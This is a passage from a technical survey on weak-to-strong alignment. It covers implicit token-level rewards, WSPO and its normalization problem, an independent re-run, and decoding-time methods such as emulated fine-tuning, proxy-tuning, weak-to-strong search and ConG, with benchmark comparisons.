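Everything so far concerns whole responses, but methods such as Direct-OPD use the individual terms δₜ. A reward that ranks responses correctly can still credit the wrong tokens. Suppose training requires the terms of a two-token response to add up to 3. The loss is the same whether the terms are 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 5 and −2.

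Rafailov and colleagues nevertheless argue, in *From r to Q*, that the terms have a definite meaning. As part of their case, they prove that each way of assigning rewards to tokens has exactly one optimal Q-function, which gives the value of choosing a token and continuing optimally, and that no two assignments share the same one. Nothing follows the last token, so its value is its reward. Working backwards from there, one can recover each earlier token's reward by subtracting the value of what comes next.

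The argument holds at the optimum, where the ambiguity in the example disappears. If training determined Δ for every possible response, it would also determine the probability p₁ of every response, and therefore the probability of each next token. But training covers only a few responses per prompt. A long response soon diverges from every other training response, and after that the data constrain only the total.

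Process reward models score the intermediate steps of a solution, and training one usually requires labels for each step. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative by Yuan and colleagues, called Implicit PRM, that requires only a label for whether the final answer was correct. Training fits σ(β · Δ) for the full response to 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't. The sum of the terms up to any point then serves as a score for the unfinished solution. PRIME, a reinforcement-learning method from 2025, uses such scores as extra rewards and keeps updating the reward model on new responses from the model being trained.

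Gao and colleagues object that this trains one quantity and uses another. The loss constrains the total for a finished response, while reinforcement learning asks for the value of a part. Their remedy, the prefix-value model, keeps the log-ratio but changes what it has to predict. For each prefix of a response, it averages the token terms so far:

v̄ₜ = (β/t) · (δ₁ + … + δₜ)

The loss trains v̄ₜ at every t to predict whether the response eventually reaches the correct answer. Correct steps in a failed solution get a negative label too, but over many responses the labels reflect how often solutions succeed from a given point.

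The paper compares the rewards on best-of-N and ProcessBench. Best-of-N measures final-answer accuracy when the reward is used to pick one of 4, 16 or 64 solutions from the model that also generated the reward's training solutions. ProcessBench measures how well the reward locates wrong steps in solutions with a different format. Q-RM is an explicit token-level reward model.

| Reward | Best-of-N, 0.6B model | Best-of-N, 8B model | ProcessBench, 0.6B | ProcessBench, 8B |
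|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-RM (explicit) | 27.1 | 47.3 | 38.2 | 45.3 |
| DPO's implicit reward | 26.3 | 46.7 | 27.8 | 42.4 |
| Implicit PRM | 25.1 | 46.7 | 25.4 | 42.2 |
| Prefix-value model | 28.1 | 46.8 | 39.1 | 45.6 |

The older implicit rewards are nearly as accurate as the explicit one at picking whole solutions, but at 0.6 billion parameters they fall more than 10 points behind at locating errors. ProcessBench changes both the task and the format, so we can't tell from the table which change causes the larger gap. The prefix-value model closes the gap while still using the log-ratio, which suggests that the weakness comes more from the training objective than from the formula.

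Token rewards can fail to help when they assign credit poorly. Reinforcement learning with verified answers alone brought the 0.6B model to an average of 14.5% on five mathematics benchmarks. Adding token rewards from DPO lowered this to 14.0%, and adding those from Implicit PRM lowered it to 13.3%, whereas prefix values raised it to 16.3%. PRIME reached 15.2%. With the 8B model, DPO's token rewards raised the average slightly, from 33.5% to 34.3%.

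Even in the improved model, a single token's term barely predicts whether the final answer will be correct. Gao and colleagues cut solutions off at random points, tried each of the five most likely next tokens and let the model finish. Over 2,500 such continuations, the correlation between a token's term and the correctness of the final answer was 0.02. A low correlation was to be expected, because one token seldom decides a long solution and one continuation per token is a noisy measure. They regard the terms as a local nudge towards text that the reward model favours, not as an estimate of the final outcome.

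### Scoring a larger model's responses

In weak-to-strong training, the small pair scores text that a larger model wrote. It will probably be less accurate on this text than on the small model's own responses or on held-out pairs from its training data. The larger model answers the same prompts in different words, which is the kind of change that hurt implicit rewards in the mathematics experiment. The larger model may also use arguments that the small model never produced. On long responses, errors in many token terms can add up.

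In a test close to this situation, Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback and had its implicit reward rank responses by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model four times as large, and by a version of Llama-3-8B after several rounds of DPO. GPT-4 supplied the preferences. On both sets of responses, the implicit reward was less accurate than an explicit reward from the same small model. They give the accuracies only in a chart. The Llama models differ from Gemma in family as well as size, so the test can't isolate the effect of size.

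Training also tests a reward harder than ranking a fixed set of pairs does, because it searches for responses that score highly. Best-of-N selection shows how widening the search can affect accuracy. When Gao and colleagues gave a 0.6B model 64 candidate solutions to choose from instead of 4, selection by the explicit reward raised accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 41.4% to 44.6%. With Implicit PRM, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 38.6%, because the extra candidates included more wrong solutions that the reward scored too highly, as well as more correct ones. With an 8B model, the same increase in candidates raised Implicit PRM's accuracy from 66.4% to 70.2%.

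How far these figures apply depends on how the small model was aligned. Razin and colleagues' analysis assumes training on preference pairs, so it applies directly to small models aligned with DPO. The small models in Direct-OPD learned from their own sampled responses through reinforcement learning, which exposes them to more varied wording than a fixed set of 2,000 pairs. Their Δ may rank responses more accurately for that reason, or less accurately because they weren't trained to rank responses with it. Lin and colleagues' procedure would settle this for any particular combination of models by sampling pairs of responses from the large model, labeling them with a trusted judge or an answer checker, and counting how often Δ matches the labels.

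## Weak-to-strong preference optimization and its results

A reward that ranks responses imperfectly may still improve a large model trained on it. In weak-to-strong preference optimization (WSPO), Zhu and colleagues train a large model to change its log-probabilities in proportion to the changes that alignment made in a small model. On chat benchmarks, the resulting models scored higher than models trained directly with DPO, which is surprising because the reward came from a weaker model.

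### The training procedure

The method first aligns the small model and keeps the checkpoints from before and after. It then takes a fixed set of prompts with one response each. Both checkpoints score every response, and the difference between their scores is Δ. Because the checkpoints and responses don't change later, Δ only has to be computed once for each response.

The large model then trains on the same responses. Let S be its own log-probability shift so far:

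S(x, y) = log P(y|x) − log P₀(y|x)

Apart from a normalization for the length of the response, WSPO minimizes the average of

[γ · S(x, y) − Δ(x, y)]²

This is zero when S = Δ/γ, or kΔ with k = 1/γ. At the usual setting of γ = 0.1, the large model should move ten times as far as the small one. If alignment raised the small model's log-probability for a 400-token response by 2, the large model should raise its own by 20. That makes the whole response almost 500 million times as likely, but the average token only about 5% more likely.

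Training moves S toward this value from either side. If S has reached 5, the next step raises the response's probability further, and if S has overshot to 30, the next step lowers it. DPO has no such stopping point, because its loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens.

WSPO doesn't need the responses in its training set to be good or labeled. If alignment made a response less likely in the small model, Δ is negative and training makes it less likely in the large model too. Supervised fine-tuning on the same set would train the large model to imitate every response, including its faults. Zhu and colleagues could therefore also run WSPO on the rejected responses from preference pairs.

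A drawback of using a fixed training set is that training is off-policy, so the large model never learns from responses it has just generated. If it develops a flaw that doesn't appear in the set, the loss can't correct it.

### The missing normalizer

The exact target P* requires a shift of kΔ(x, y) − log N(x), where N(x) is the sum of P₀(y|x) · exp(kΔ(x, y)) over all possible responses. The WSPO loss treats N(x) as 1. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, N(x) is 1.22 at k = 1 and about 308 at k = 10.

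The ratios p₁/p₀ in that example were 0.6, 1 and 2, and their tenth powers are 0.006, 1 and 1,024. Multiplying these by the large model's starting probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 gives 0.0012, 0.5 and 307.2, so almost the entire sum comes from C. The table compares the shifts that WSPO trains the model toward with those that lead to P*. The last row gives the distribution that minimizes the WSPO loss if the training set contains all three responses equally often and the model can represent any distribution.

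| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift that makes the WSPO loss zero, 10Δ | −5.1 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Shift at the exact target | −10.8 | −5.7 | 1.2 |
| Probability at the exact target | 0.000004 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| Probability at the lowest WSPO loss | 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

No distribution can produce all the shifts in the first row at once, because C would need a probability of 307. The best compromise gives C 84% instead of 99.8%. C is then about five times as likely as B, a ratio the exact target reaches when k is only about 3. Leaving out the normalizer weakens the shift here, so a strength of 10 in WSPO is milder than a strength of 10 in a method that optimizes the penalized objective.

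The outcome also depends on which responses the set contains, although P* doesn't. If the set contains only B, the loss is zero from the start and the model learns nothing, whereas P* would nearly eliminate B. If it contains A and B, the model can fit both exactly by giving A 0.1%, B 50% and C the remaining 49.9%. C gains probability only because the probability taken from A has to go somewhere, and in a real model it could go to any of an enormous number of other responses, good or bad.

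For long responses, N(x) can be far larger than in the example. Suppose Δ is normally distributed across the large model's responses to a prompt, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At k = 10, log N(x) is then k²/2 = 50. The exact target would sharply lower the probability of nearly every response the model normally gives and concentrate on very rare ones with an extreme Δ. WSPO's target is much more moderate, raising or lowering the log-probability of a typical response by about 10.

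Comparing pairs of responses would remove the problem. One could train the large model so that γ times the difference between its shifts on the two responses matches the difference in Δ. The log N(x) term would then cancel, as log Z(x) does in DPO. Preference datasets already contain two responses per prompt, and this version would still need no labels saying which is better.

### Whole responses or prefixes

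Zhu and colleagues define the loss for whole responses, but the gradient they print compares the two shifts at each prefix (the response up to a given token), which is not equivalent to comparing them over the whole response.

In an earlier example, alignment changed the small model's log-probabilities for three tokens by 0.18, 0.69 and 0. At k = 1, a loss for the whole response requires only that the large model's changes add up to 0.88. Either increases of 0.88, 0 and 0 or equal increases for all three tokens would satisfy it. A loss that compares every prefix requires totals of 0.18 after the first token, 0.88 after the second and 0.88 after the third. The large model can match all three totals only by matching the small model's change at every token.

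The difference matters because each token term partly reflects how the small model would probably continue. This influence cancels out only when the terms are summed over a finished response. A loss on the total therefore doesn't constrain how the large model makes the response more likely. A prefix-wise loss gives more detailed guidance, but that guidance partly reflects which steps are promising for the small model. Zhu and colleagues have released their code, so anyone repeating the work can follow it instead of choosing between the two formulas.

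### Summaries and dialogue

Zhu and colleagues' simplest experiment is the one already mentioned, in which WSPO passed a small model's preference for summaries of 20 to 30 tokens on to a larger model. A program can measure success by counting tokens, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the text. The experiment shows that the shift can transfer an intended behaviour to another model, but not that it can transfer one harder to specify than length.

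For dialogue, the researchers used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, a collection of conversations with human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. The WSPO model won 61.8% of its comparisons, and a model trained with DPO won 57.8%. This 4-point lead is small for tests of this kind. If each model had 500 independent comparisons, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points.

WSPO was also much faster than PPO, taking 54 minutes instead of 95 to 120 hours. Most of the difference arises because the large model only scores existing text instead of writing new responses. As with Direct-OPD, a full comparison should also include aligning the small model.

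### Results on Arena-Hard

Zhu and colleagues' main evidence comes from general chat benchmarks. The Arena-Hard win rate of Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, rose from 39.7% to 49.6%. They also report a length-controlled win rate of 47.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and a score of 7.33 on MT-Bench. The table gives the Arena-Hard win rates in percent. "DPO" means ordinary preference training of the large model.

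| Large model | Small pair | Before | DPO | WSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 1.5B | 39.7 | 39.3 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 0.5B | 39.7 | 39.3 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2-7B-Base | 1.5B | 5.3 | 10.7 | 29.0 |

Llama 3.1 8B, from a different family, rose from 48.3% to 57.2%.

If each of the 500 prompts in Arena-Hard counted as one independent win or loss, the standard error would be 2.2 points for a win rate near 50% and about 3 points for the difference between two models. The 10-point lead over DPO on the chat model is therefore unlikely to be chance. The 5-point gain from the 0.5-billion-parameter pair and the gap between the 0.5B and 1.5B pairs are less certain. If the 5-point gain is real, a model with a fourteenth of the parameters can supply a useful reward.

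The base model, which had only been pretrained, improved the most. It started at 5.3%, so it had the most to gain from simply learning how to answer a user. This makes it harder to tell whether it learned from the pair of small models which answers are better or mainly what an answer looks like.

Other small pairs worked less well. When the pair consisted of a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version, the score rose only from 7.7% to 9.3%. Such a pair covers all of post-training and not just its last stage, so the shift between the two models is probably larger and more varied, which would make the missing normalizer a bigger problem. An extension to vision-language models, which take images as well as text, also gave weak results. None of the experiments measured safety.

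### Where the gain comes from

If Δ were simply a less accurate copy of the reward that DPO learns on the large model, WSPO should do no better than DPO. As a control, Zhu and colleagues aligned the 7B model with DPO, then returned to its starting checkpoint and retrained it with WSPO, using the shift from its own DPO training instead of the small pair's.

At k = 1, this should reproduce the DPO model. It is also the only setting where omitting the normalizer does no harm, because if P₀ and p₀ are the same model, N(x) is the sum of the aligned model's probabilities, which is 1. As expected, the retrained model scored close to the DPO model, at 10.9% against 11.2%. The squared loss alone therefore does not explain the gain, since it gives about the same score when the shift is the same and there is no extrapolation.

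At k = 10, the 7B model reached 15.3% with its own shift and 27.7% with the shift from the 1.5B pair, under the same judge. Extrapolation therefore accounts for about 4 of the 16.5 points between DPO and WSPO with the small pair. Those 4 points are only about twice their standard error, by the same rough calculation as before. The other 12 points, about five times their standard error, come from using the small model's shift instead of the large model's own. Zhu and colleagues say they cannot explain this amplification.

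The control uses the same k for both shifts, but the shifts themselves may differ in size. Aligning a 1.5B model may change its log-probabilities more than aligning a 7B model does, since the amount depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the model. If the small model's Δ were typically three times as large, using it with k = 10 would push the 7B model as far as using the 7B model's own Δ with k = 30. Part of the 12 points could then come from extrapolation. Measuring the average size of Δ in both pairs and repeating the control at several values of k would show how much.

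The small model may also have learned something different. Razin and colleagues observed that DPO can fit its training pairs almost perfectly, and it can do so by picking up accidental features of particular responses. A smaller model has less capacity for this, so a larger share of its shift might consist of general tendencies that apply to many prompts. Multiplying those tendencies by ten would help more than multiplying accidental features, which would explain the result. But the tendencies could be either useful, such as answering the user's question, or superficial, such as writing more and adding headings.

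### The DPO baseline, the judges and length

DPO did not improve the chat model in these experiments, where its score went from 39.7% to 39.3%. DPO did much better in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), raising Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 33.8% to 44.3% on Arena-Hard and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct from 20.2% to 29.3%. There, each model wrote five responses to a prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst as a training pair. These models differ from Qwen2-7B-Instruct in size and version, so the gains might not carry over exactly, but they are about as large as the gain from WSPO. WSPO's lead over DPO may therefore be partly due to a weak DPO run.

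The comparison is also uneven in strength, because a shift at k = 10 corresponds to dividing the KL penalty coefficient by ten. A fair test of WSPO would include DPO with a much smaller β. The control at k = 10 partly addresses this for the base model, where the extra strength added only about 4 points, but not for the chat model, where DPO failed to improve the starting score.

Arena-Hard scores also depend on the judge. *LSC-DPO* (2026) re-evaluated the public Llama3-8B-base checkpoints from the study of SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. The original SimPO study used a GPT-4 Turbo model as the Arena-Hard judge. With GPT-4.1 as judge, every preference-trained checkpoint scored below the one that had only supervised fine-tuning, both on the original benchmark and on a newer version with harder prompts. Preference training still appeared to help on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench.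 The test did not include WSPO, but if changing the judge can reverse the ranking of preference-trained and fine-tuned models, a 10-point gain under one judge does not establish an equal gain in quality.

Length could account for part of the gain. Preference training often makes responses longer, which is why *LSC-DPO* uses the length-controlled win rate as its main measure on AlpacaEval 2. A strength of 10 would amplify any such tendency in the small pair's shift, and the raw Arena-Hard win rate isn't corrected for length. The length-controlled AlpacaEval score of 47.0% suggests that WSPO does more than make responses longer, although the correction doesn't remove the effect of other stylistic features that judges favor, such as lists and headings. Repeating the self-transfer control with the length correction, and reporting response lengths, would show whether the unexplained 12 points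 remain after correcting for length.

### An independent re-run

Few other teams have reported results for WSPO. The closest to a replication is *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, which uses WSPO as a baseline for a competing method, ConG, and reports that WSPO made the large models worse. Feng and colleagues' Direct-OPD is not a replication, because it trains on the large model's own responses with a different objective.

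The small models were 3-billion-parameter chat models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, each used before and after the DPO training described above. The large models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct. The table shows Arena-Hard win rates in percent, first with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and then with GPT-5.

| Training of the large model | Qwen, GPT-4 Turbo | Qwen, GPT-5 | Llama, GPT-4 Turbo | Llama, GPT-5 |
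|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 34.9 | 25.2 | 20.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the unaligned small model's responses | 31.3 | 25.3 | 13.8 | 8.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the aligned small model's responses | 40.7 | 35.5 | 25.9 | 21.0 |
| WSPO | 33.7 | 28.1 | 16.9 | 12.5 |
| ConG, first stage | 57.8 | 52.0 | 39.2 | 34.8 |
| ConG, both stages | 61.2 | 55.8 | 43.3 | 38.5 |

WSPO lowered the score by 6 to 8 points for both models under both judges. On AlpacaEval 2, the Qwen model's length-controlled win rate fell from 32.3% to 18.6%, and the Llama model's fell from 28.1% to 17.3%. After its own DPO training, the small Qwen model reached 44.3% on Arena-Hard, so using it directly would have been better than using it to train the larger one with WSPO.

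Zhu and colleagues, however, originally trained on responses from an external dataset. The ConG team replaced these with responses written by the small model, because they wanted every method to learn only from that model. They say this change naturally reduces WSPO's performance. They also ran WSPO at its default settings for one epoch, a single pass through the data, but tuned a central parameter of their own method for each small model.

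The source of the responses affects WSPO training, even though it doesn't change the target P*, because the loss has no normalizer and the set covers only a few responses. If the aligned checkpoint p₁ wrote the responses, the average of Δ over them equals KL(p₁ ‖ p₀), which is never negative, so on average the training target is an increase in probability. If such a response has a Δ of 5, then at k = 10 the large model has to raise its log-probability by 50, even if it would have given a better answer itself. Training then becomes a kind of imitation of the small model. If the unaligned checkpoint wrote the responses, the average of Δ is zero or negative. The loss then mostly trains the large model to avoid those responses, without determining what should replace them.

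The first account, imitation, fits the Qwen scores fairly well. After WSPO, the large Qwen model scored 33.7% on Arena-Hard, close to the 33.8% that the small Qwen model scored before alignment. The large Llama model fell to 16.9%, below its small counterpart's 20.2%, so imitation can't fully explain the Llama result.

The failure was not due to a lack of useful information in the small pairs, because ConG obtained large gains from the same ones. Its first stage lets the small pair write new responses. At each step it picks the token with the highest value of

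log p₁ − (1 − α) · log p₀

where both probabilities are for the next token and α is a setting between 0 and 1. This choice is the same as taking the most likely token under p₀ · (p₁/p₀)^k, with k = 1/α. (ConG also excludes tokens that p₁ considers very unlikely and penalizes repetition.) With α at 0.5 for Qwen and 0.4 for Llama, the small pair writes as if alignment had moved the small model 2 or 2.5 times as far. The large model learns from these responses by supervised fine-tuning. In the second stage, DPO trains it to prefer them to responses that it has written itself.

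Fine-tuning the large Qwen model on the aligned small model's ordinary responses barely changed its score, leaving it at 40.7%. Fine-tuning it on responses produced by extrapolating the shift within the small model raised the score to 57.8%. The training method was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the responses.

WSPO also reduced the large models' accuracy on tests that need no judge. The ConG team used seven, including multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.9 points for Qwen and 1.7 for Llama. On GSM8K, Qwen fell from 80.4% to 77.1% and Llama from 75.3% to 73.2%. Both stages of ConG left the GSM8K scores almost unchanged, at 80.2% for Qwen and 75.7% for Llama.

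WSPO was the slowest of the methods with reported training times. On L40 GPUs, it took 17.0 GPU-hours for the Qwen model, compared with 10.7 to 11.2 for fine-tuning on the small model's responses and 13.8 for ConG. The ConG figure excludes generating the responses with the small pair, which is slower than ordinary sampling because both checkpoints have to process every token. WSPO needs little compute compared with PPO, but not compared with other methods that train on a fixed set of responses.

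## Using the shift during generation compared with training on it

Before WSPO, researchers used small models' shifts to steer large models without training them. These decoding-time methods run the small pair alongside the large model and change the output without changing the large model's weights. In theory they have the same target P* as training, but in practice they approach it differently. They also differ from training in the compute they use, the control they give and the access they need.

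### Adding the shift at every token

Mitchell and colleagues introduced emulated fine-tuning in October 2023. At each step, the large model and both small checkpoints process the text so far and output probabilities for the next token. The method samples that token from

P̃(yₜ|x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ∝ P₀(yₜ|x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) · exp(k δₜ)

where δₜ is the small pair's log-ratio for the token, then appends it and repeats. The main experiments used k = 1. GPT-4 judged responses to 256 dialogue prompts and 256 questions from a Reddit forum, looking for factual errors and estimating how likely a user was to be satisfied. On a scale where the small aligned model scores 0 and the large aligned model scores 1, emulated fine-tuning reached nearly 0.7 for factuality, averaged over three model families. Helpfulness improved less. In the reverse experiment, which applied a large pair's shift to a small pretrained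 model, helpfulness improved more than factuality.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) used the same formula in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* and called it proxy-tuning. They wrote it in terms of logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities, which makes no difference once the probabilities are rescaled. They steered the Llama 2 models with 13 billion (13B) and 70B parameters, using the 7B model before and after chat training. Averaged over five measures, this closed 91% of the gap between the untuned and officially aligned models at 13B, and 88% at 70B.

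The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives results for the 70B model in percent. The last row uses a different pair of small models, the 7B model before and after training on code.

| | Small aligned model | 70B, untuned | 70B, steered | 70B, directly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate on open-ended instructions | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
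| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| CodexEval, solved within ten attempts | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 |

Anyone who uses proxy-tuning already has the small aligned model, so its score is the more useful baseline. Measured from that baseline, steering closes 70% of the gap to the directly aligned model on AlpacaFarm, but only 31% on GSM8K and 9% on CodexEval. The steered 13B model scored 65.7% on CodexEval, lower than the small code model. Liu and colleagues suggest that extra general pretraining adds little once a model has specialized in code.

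### Why reweighting each token misses the target

The formula above rescales probabilities at every token, whereas P* rescales them once, over complete responses. The two can give quite different results when the large model is good at something that the small model is bad at.

Suppose a response has two tokens. The first gives the method, algebra or trial and error, and the second gives the answer, right or wrong. Before alignment, the small model picks each method half the time. It gets the right answer 10% of the time with algebra and 30% of the time with trial and error. The large model also picks each method half the time. It gets the right answer 90% of the time with algebra, but does no better than the small model with trial and error.

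Right answers receive reward during alignment, whichever method produced them, and the small model reaches the optimum. The table shows the probability of each response at k = 1.

| | p₀ | p₁ | Ratio p₁/p₀ | P₀ | Token by token | Target P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, right | 0.05 | 0.15 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.675 |
| Algebra, wrong | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0125 |
| Trial and error, right | 0.15 | 0.45 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
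| Trial and error, wrong | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.0875 |

The small model usually gets algebra wrong, so alignment lowered its probability of using algebra from 50% to 37.5%. The ratio for the first token is therefore 0.75 for algebra and 1.25 for trial and error. Applying these ratios to the large model also lowers its probability of using algebra to 37.5%, although algebra is by far its better method. P* raises that probability to 69%. The large model's share of right answers rises from 60% to 82% with token-by-token reweighting and would rise to 90% under P*.

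The missing information is in the second step. After algebra, the large model's probabilities for the two answers, multiplied by the small pair's ratios, add up to 3.67. After trial and error they add up to 1. The larger sum means that algebra leads to well-rewarded answers in the large model, but by then the method has already chosen the first token, and rescaling divides the sum away. In general, token-by-token reweighting gives a response the probability

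P₀(y|x) · exp(k Δ(x, y)) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ)

where Zₜ is the sum at step t. This equals P* only if the product of the sums is the same for every response. One such case is a large model identical to the small model before alignment, with k = 1, because every sum is then 1.

*Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks* (2016) describes this problem as label bias, a weak ability to revise early decisions when later evidence counts against them. It proves that models normalized over whole sequences can represent more distributions than models normalized at each step, but the proof concerns models that score each decision using only the input up to that point. A language model trained on the full Δ doesn't have to share this weakness, because it can learn to choose algebra 69% of the time in anticipation of what it will write next. Training can still inherit the gap when it pushes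 the large model toward a decoding-time mixture, as W2S-OPD, an on-policy method from 2026, does.

### Searching over longer chunks

*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) searches over the large model's continuations without changing its token probabilities. It keeps W partial responses. In each round, the large model generates K continuations of L tokens for each one, the small pair scores all W · K results by their Δ so far, and the W highest-scoring results go on to the next round. When all W responses are complete, the search returns the one with the highest Δ. The score doesn't include the large model's probabilities, but they still affect the result because the large model generates all the text. The number of candidates therefore plays the role of the strength k.

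In the two-token example, suppose the search keeps one response and samples four candidates per round. With chunks of one token, it compares methods before any answers are generated. It picks trial and error 94% of the time, whenever at least one of the four candidates uses it, and the final answer is right 77% of the time. With chunks of two tokens, it compares finished responses and picks a right one unless all four are wrong, so 97% of its answers are right, more than the 90% under P*. But three quarters of the right answers use algebra, as under P*.

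Longer chunks aren't always better, because a search that chooses only at the end of a long response can't keep a promising start and discard a poor ending. Zhou and colleagues found that short chunks worked best for writing positive movie reviews and intermediate chunks worked best for summarizing Reddit posts. With the best of five strengths, k = 4, token-by-token reweighting beat the search on movie reviews, but the search did better on summaries. They suggest that small wording changes can make a review positive, while a good summary depends on longer passages.

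"Weak-to-Strong Search" used chunks of 30 tokens to steer models that were already aligned, and tested them on AlpacaEval 2. The two small pairs were Zephyr 7B before and after DPO and a pair from the Tulu 2 family. Neither small aligned model had a length-controlled win rate above 13.2%. The win rate of Llama-3-70B-Instruct rose from 34.4% to 37.9% with the Zephyr pair and to 39.1% with the Tulu pair. Best-of-N, which is the same search with one chunk for the whole response, raised it to 36.6% with Zephyr and 36.0% with Tulu. Across five large models and both pairs, chunked search beat best-of-N in all ten cases, by 0.5 to 3.5 points.

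Token-by-token reweighting hardly changed the win rates of the two Llama 2 chat models it applied to. The 70B model's win rate went from 16.2% to 15.5% with the Zephyr pair and to 16.6% with the Tulu pair, while search reached about 19% with either. But two separate reward models scored reweighting with the Tulu pair slightly above search for the 70B model, so the size of search's advantage depends partly on the judge.

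### Cost, control and access

A trained model runs alone, whereas emulated fine-tuning has to run three models for every token. When the small models have a tenth of the large model's parameters, they add only about a fifth to the arithmetic, but the slowdown can be larger. In Mitchell and colleagues' test with Llama 2 on the Reddit questions, 70B emulated fine-tuning produced 6.1 tokens per second, compared with 9.3 for the 70B model alone. Having the small aligned model propose blocks of tokens for the other models to check in a single pass raised the speed to 15.1 tokens per second without changing the output. This speedup is possible because the small aligned model's predictions match the combined system's on most tokens. Ordinary large models can also use this method, known as speculative decoding, so it doesn't remove the disadvantage. Search uses extra computation for a different reason,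 which is that it discards most of what the large model generates. Zhou and colleagues sampled four continuations at a time for 70B models and sixteen for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Training on the shift takes more compute at first but no extra compute per answer, so it suits a model with many users. But it fixes the strength k, so changing k requires another training run. When the shift is applied during generation, a user can change k for each question. Liu and colleagues varied k from 0.2 to 2 on TruthfulQA and found that answers became steadily more truthful as k increased. Answers were most informative at 0.4, perhaps because stronger steering made the model decline to answer more often. Mitchell and colleagues mixed two shifts, one from a small model trained to be helpful and the other from one trained to be harmless. By changing the proportions, they could trade one quality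 for the other without retraining.

During generation, a misjudgement by the small pair affects only the current answer, and switching off the pair restores the original model. Training writes repeated misjudgements into the weights, but it may average out isolated ones because the model sees many responses, whereas decoding applies every ratio directly. Very unlikely tokens are a particular risk because models estimate tiny probabilities poorly. If the unaligned small model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the large model gives it one in ten thousand, emulated fine-tuning multiplies the aligned small model's probability by 100. Mitchell and colleagues tried ignoring this factor for tokens outside the most likely 95% under the small aligned model. Factual errors fell from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, but a stricter cut-off of 90% raised them to 0.352, so the filter had no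 clear benefit.

Leaving the weights unchanged may also preserve knowledge. Liu and colleagues note that fine-tuning sometimes makes models forget what they learned earlier. On TruthfulQA, 92.3% of the steered 70B model's open-ended answers were true, compared with 85.8% for the directly aligned model, and the steered model's share of informative answers was only one point lower.

The methods also need different kinds of access. Training on Δ needs the large model's weights. Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning need its probabilities for every possible next token, and it must share a vocabulary with the small pair. OpenAI's interface showed only the five most likely tokens for GPT-3.5, so Liu and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions about recent news and reweighted the four answer letters. Their small pair was Llama 2 7B before and after further training on news articles retrieved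 for those questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, although the updated small model reached only 37.2% on its own. Search needs only text from the large model. It raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of another version of GPT-3.5 from 16.0% to 20.1%, but best-of-N did almost as well at 19.6%. Repeated calls to the interface were expensive, so the chunks in the search had to be 100 tokens long.

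A decoding-time method runs the small pair on each new prompt, so its success on an unfamiliar prompt depends on whether the pair's shift is still sensible there. A trained model relies only on what it learned from its training prompts, which could be a weakness if those prompts were narrow. Training could still be the better option if the large model learns a general tendency from the small pair's scores and applies it where unusual wording would make the pair's own shift unreliable.

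### Tests of both uses

In a preliminary experiment on movie reviews, Zhou and colleagues tried both search and training with the same pair of small models, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) before and after DPO. A sentiment classifier supplied both the preferences and the final scores. The small aligned model scored 4.6. With search using sixteen continuations of five tokens, GPT2-large scored 4.84 and Llama 2 7B scored 4.05.

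They then trained both larger models with PPO, using Δ as the reward. They report that both surpassed the small aligned model, a result known as weak-to-strong generalization. For Llama 2 7B, that would put training clearly ahead of search. Scores also rose on validation prompts, so some of what the models learned carried over to new reviews. Giving the reward every few tokens worked better than giving the total at the end. However, these results come from one easy task, and the search was untuned.

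Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) compared decoding with training more systematically in *PoEM*, but among models of the same size. They trained copies of Qwen3-0.6B on different rewards, then combined the copies' shifts token by token to predict the outcome of training on a new reward. When the new reward was a weighted sum of the old ones, the combination recovered most of the gain from reinforcement learning, and its errors were often comparable to the difference between two training runs. This supports using shifts as rewards during generation. It is weaker evidence about small-to-large transfer, because all the copies started from one checkpoint and so avoided the kind of mismatch that caused trouble in the algebra example.

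### Training on text generated with the shift

ConG, from October 2025, uses the shift during generation but produces an ordinary trained model. In its first stage, described in the previous section, the small pair generates the training text by choosing the token with the highest log p₁ − (1 − α) · log p₀ at each step. Only this stage requires the extra computation of running two small checkpoints.

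Unlike emulated fine-tuning, ConG's first stage applies the shift to the small model's own probabilities. For the earlier question about Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace, this would favour cities over years even more strongly, but it couldn't supply the right city. The large model can still contribute its abilities when it is trained on the text generated in this stage. After fine-tuning on the same kind of contrastive responses, the 3B Qwen model scored 51.8% on Arena-Hard, 6 points below the 7B model. The 3B Llama model scored 31.6%, almost 8 points below the 8B model.

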